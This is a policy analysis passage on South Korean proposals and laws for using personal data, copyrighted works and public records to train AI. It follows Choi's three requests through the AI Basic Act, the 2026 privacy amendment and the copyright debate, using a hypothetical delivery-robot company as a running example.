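Choi's first request was a sandbox for personal information. South Korea already had regulatory sandboxes, which let selected projects operate for a time under relaxed rules and supervision. Choi told the committee that the existing sandbox mainly eased the rules on entering a market and did not lift laws that prohibit particular acts. A start-up might get permission to run a robot on the pavement but still break privacy law by training its software on the faces the robot films. Choi wanted companies to be allowed to train on original personal information, with faces, names and voices left in, or to train in a secure environment. He wanted either arrangement to fit with the Personal Information Protection Act.

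On copyright, Choi said companies should be able to collect and use works for training without consent, as long as the law set up a system of "post-facto, low-cost yet reasonable compensation". He seems to have wanted this partly because it is hard to tell whose data a developer is using, although the newspaper's English translation is unclear here. Under an ordinary licence, the developer has to find the owner and agree a price before copying anything.

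Choi's third request concerned public data. He said the government holds a lot of meaningful data that it does not release, partly because it contains personal information. He proposed a licence under which the state would evaluate companies and let the successful ones train on the data. Basic responsibility would pass to those companies, which would answer for any personal information their services later exposed or generated. This would probably make officials more willing to release records, since they now take a risk by doing so and gain nothing from the resulting model.

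### An illustration: street video, news articles and public records

Suppose a Korean company is building a model to guide delivery robots and answer questions about the neighbourhoods they serve. It wants to train the model on video from its robots, a local newspaper's archive, and the city's accident reports, which name the people involved. The table applies Choi's three proposals to this example.

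| Data | Who consents | Who pays | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street video | Not the pedestrians; a regulator admits the project to the sandbox | Nobody, as far as Choi said | Choi did not say; presumably the company, if it breaks the sandbox's conditions |
| News articles | Nobody in advance | The company pays the newspaper afterwards | Choi did not say; presumably the company, if it fails to pay |
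| Accident reports | Not the people named; the state licenses the company | Choi mentioned no fee | The company, if personal information leaks or the model generates it |

The people in the data do not consent in any of the three cases, and only the newspaper receives money. Under the proposals, if the model reveals the name of an injured cyclist who appears in both the newspaper and the accident report, the company could deny that the licensed records were the source. A workable licence would need a rule for such cases.

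### What the Act says about training data

The Act the Assembly passed in December 2024 contains none of the three exceptions, so the robot company gained no new permission to use any of its three sources. The Act's main provision on training data, Article 15, covers government policy and the central data platform, which ITIF treats as industrial promotion. The Act also defers to other laws. Kyoungsic Min told Andrews that where the Act overlaps with the Personal Information Protection Act, businesses must follow whichever requirement is stricter.

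Rights holders gained nothing either, since the judiciary committee passed the bill without the list of training data that Jeong Hyang-mi of the culture ministry had requested. Min said the ministry had also raised the question of making companies store their training data, but that the final text omitted this too.

The omission affects Choi's second proposal, because a company can pay owners after training only if someone knows which works it used. Article 34 requires operators of high-impact AI to explain their training data in outline, but a novelist could not learn from an outline whether the data included a particular book. Paying owners later would probably require something like the list Jeong requested.

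### Personal data: from sandbox to standing exception

Choi's first request has come closest to becoming law, though in a different statute and form. On 20 August 2026 the Assembly amended the Personal Information Protection Act to let companies and institutions reuse lawfully collected personal data for developing AI. Bang Eun-ju (2026), in *"AI용 데이터 쉽게 활용"*, traces the amendment to two bills from early 2025, by Min Byung-deok and Koh Dong-jin. There is no evidence that either lawmaker was following Choi.

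Before the amendment, a company that wanted to use personal data for a new purpose needed separate consent or another legal basis. Otherwise it had to anonymise the data or pseudonymise it, which means removing or replacing details so that nobody can identify a person without additional information. The new exception has three conditions:

- Anonymised or pseudonymised data would make the AI difficult to develop.
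- The project meets a public or social need.
- The applicant adopts stronger safeguards, and the Personal Information Protection Commission approves the use.

The commission has 30 days to decide on a new kind of application and 15 days if it has already handled a similar one. Applicants have to assess the risks beforehand if they use sensitive information or identification numbers, and they have to describe the use in their privacy policies.

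This goes further than a sandbox in one respect, because a sandbox exemption normally lasts two years and cannot exceed four. The commission gave that limit as one reason for the change. It also acknowledged that the sandbox had already let some projects use original video and voice recordings. If Choi meant in 2024 that the sandbox never lifted such restrictions, he was wrong, but he said "mainly", and there were few such projects.

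In *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, patent attorney Kwon Eun-gu (2026) describes some recent sandbox exemptions. In May 2026 the science ministry let a project film emergency patients, many of them unconscious, without prior consent, on condition that it sought consent afterwards and removed identifying details. On the same day it allowed the use of original video to make delivery robots safer. Kwon is concerned that the patients and pedestrians never applied to join the sandbox. Companies remain liable for damages, but Kwon thinks they should also have to test their limits on data access, sharing and storage as seriously as they test the technology.

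*Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025), a study by the state-funded Korea Legislation Research Institute, broadly supports reform but sets out more fundamental privacy objections to the new exception. Critics ask why companies need original data when the law already lets them use pseudonymised data. They fear that a broad exception for AI would make the rest of the privacy law ineffective and excessively restrict people's right to control their own information. They also doubt that anyone can define "public interest" or "social interest" precisely enough to limit the exception.

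Companies have the opposite worry. KLRI thinks most of them would find it very hard to show that anonymised or pseudonymised data would not be enough. The robot company has a fairly good case for its video, because blurring people might remove the small movements that show whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road. It would have a much weaker case for using the same video to train a general chatbot. The European Union's AI Act is narrower still, letting companies reuse personal data inside an official sandbox only to develop, train and test a specific system. KLRI considers this provision practically useless for general-purpose AI.

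The Korean exception takes effect on 9 March 2027. Park Jin-young (2026) reported on 23 November, in *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정*, that a draft decree would require users of the exception to appoint a responsible person and delete the data when they no longer need it. Park added the next day, in *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열려*, that high-risk projects would have to control access strictly.

Deleting the video does not necessarily remove a person from the model. KLRI warns that AI may retain personal data and expose it long afterwards. In his column of 8 September, Choi also listed separating individuals from a trained model among the problems privacy law has to solve. He offered no solution there and did not mention the amendment the Assembly had passed 19 days earlier. His remark that consent alone cannot cope with AI's use of data supports the case for an exception, but it does not address the critics'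 question of why pseudonymised data is inadequate.

### Copyright: paying after use

In December 2025 the National AI Strategy Committee proposed something close to Choi's second exception, under the slogan "use first, compensate later". Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't committee faces backlash after 'use first, settle later' AI data training* reported that the draft covered works whose owners were hard to identify, as well as works with known owners who had not explicitly opted out. Baek Eun-ok, who led the committee's work on data, said legal uncertainty was making developers avoid such data altogether. Korean law already allowed use before payment for a few purposes, such as educational materials.

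Rights holders objected strongly. A representative of the Korea Music Copyright Association argued that calling the payments compensation instead of usage fees would weaken creators' bargaining power. This objection applies directly to Choi's proposal, because a newspaper entitled only to payment afterwards can't hold out for a better price by refusing permission. It has to accept the set rate or dispute it, and Choi wanted the rate to be low. Park Ga-young (2026), in *South Korean creator, copyright groups oppose ‘use first, pay later’ stance*, reported that creators' groups said in a joint statement that the plan would weaken their control over their own works.

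Choi Sung-jai, a law professor at Sejong University, questioned the comparison with education. He told Korea JoongAng Daily that society first had to agree whether AI development has comparable public value, and warned that foreign companies could profit from Korean content.

The industry was divided over later payment. In January 2026, Asia Business Daily's *AI Industry and Copyright Holders at Odds* described a meeting where Park Yeon-jeong of a software industry association said small companies could not realistically get permission for every work, which supports Choi's proposal. But Cho Young-gi of the Korea Internet Corporations Association doubted that anyone would agree to a government formula for compensation, and thought start-ups would struggle with the procedures. In practice, "low-cost yet reasonable" may combine incompatible demands from the two sides.

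The committee told the same meeting that "use first" would not cover works with clear owners and an existing market, including news, books, music and video. It approved the final plan on 25 February, according to Financial News' *Action Plan to Become a Top Three Global AI Power Kicks Off* (2026). The plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), still supports ordinary trading where a market exists and applies "use first" where none exists, unless the owner has marked a refusal. The committee also wanted fair use, which normally requires neither permission nor payment, to cover some public-interest projects.

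If the narrower plan became law, the robot company would have to negotiate with the newspaper before training, whereas Choi's version would have let it start at once. The company could still use anonymous posts about local potholes first and pay later. The narrower version seems easier to defend, because the objection about bargaining power is strong for a newspaper that already sells its archive but much weaker for a work whose owner nobody can find.

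The plan is only a set of recommendations, and the culture ministry was due to prepare a revision of the Copyright Act by mid-2026. In October, Cheon Young-cheol (2026) wrote in *AI 학습 자료와 저작권 논란* that there was still no clear rule on whether a company that buys and scans books owes an extra fee for training. The large bookseller Kyobo had refused bulk orders from abroad for one copy of each title because it suspected the buyers wanted the books for AI.

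Cheon also reported that 21 books by Korean authors were on the list for compensation in Anthropic's American copyright settlement, which pays 1.5 billion dollars for about 480,000 works, or roughly 3,100 dollars each. The settlement resolved claims over pirated copies, so the figure is not a market price for training, but Korean authors can now compare it with any "low-cost" rate. Cheon thinks their main difficulty is finding out whether a company used their books.

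The government's most concrete step so far relies on AI developers getting permission first. Lee Seon-min (2026) reported in *AI 학습용 저작물 이용 기준 마련* that the culture ministry would present two standard contracts on 26 November, one for licensing works for AI training and one for transferring the copyright. The ministry had planned to issue them by the third quarter and now aims for the end of the year.

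Choi does not seem to have replied to the rights holders directly. In his September column, he promised to discuss the copyright dispute over training data but took no position on it.

### Public records and non-personal data

The government has not adopted anything like Choi's public data licence. The action plan aims to make public data easier to find, because South Korea has around 200 data platforms with poor common standards and out-of-date content. It also calls for a law requiring government projects to register their training data on a shared site. This would cover only data that is neither sensitive nor exclusive, so it would leave out the closed records Choi was talking about.

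The new privacy exception might help a little. Public institutions can apply for it, so the city could seek approval to train its own model on the accident reports. It is less clear whether the city could give the reports to the robot company, since the exception is for reusing data that the applicant has lawfully collected.

Choi's proposal to hold the company liable is less novel than the licence, because companies in the existing sandbox already remain liable for damages. Liability is also the weaker protection for the people named in the records, because compensation cannot make a leaked injury report private again and a start-up may not have the money to pay. The evaluation before the licence would therefore have to provide most of the protection, and Choi did not explain what it would test.

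Ahn Se-jun reported in August that a bill from lawmaker Chae Hyun-il would make public bodies check security, restrict system access and prevent data leaks when they use AI. The bill would put more responsibility on public bodies, whereas Choi wanted to shift it to companies.

Lee Hun-ki said the bill on non-personal training data, filed on 26 June 2026, would fill a legal gap in areas that the Personal Information Protection Act does not directly regulate. If it passes, the robot company could rely on it to use traffic counts or video of empty roads, but not footage of recognisable pedestrians or information about named accident victims. The newspaper archive is harder to classify because an article about a new bridge, for example, may contain no personal information but still be under copyright, and Ahn's summary of the bill does not mention copyright.

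Another bill, from Kim Tae-nyeon, would amend the law on the data industry. KLRI describes provisions for valuing training data, certifying its quality and drawing up standard contracts for its sale. Like the culture ministry's contracts, these provisions would help when a company and a data owner are both willing to make a deal.
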